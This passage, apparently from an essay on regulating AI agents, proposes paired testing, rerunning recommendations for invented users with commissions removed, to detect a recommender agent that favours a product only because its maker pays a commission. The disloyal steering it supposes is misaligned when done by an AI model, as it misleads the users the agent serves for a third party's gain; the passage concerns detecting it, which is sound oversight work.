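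Regulators could test agents much as American housing investigators have long tested landlords. Landlords who turn people away because of race seldom admit it, so investigators send two applicants who differ mainly in race and compare the answers. Regulators could require a provider to rerun a sample of recommendations for invented users with the commissions removed, and check whether the choices changed. If machine B came top only when its maker was paying a commission, they would have good evidence of disloyalty without reading Ana's file.
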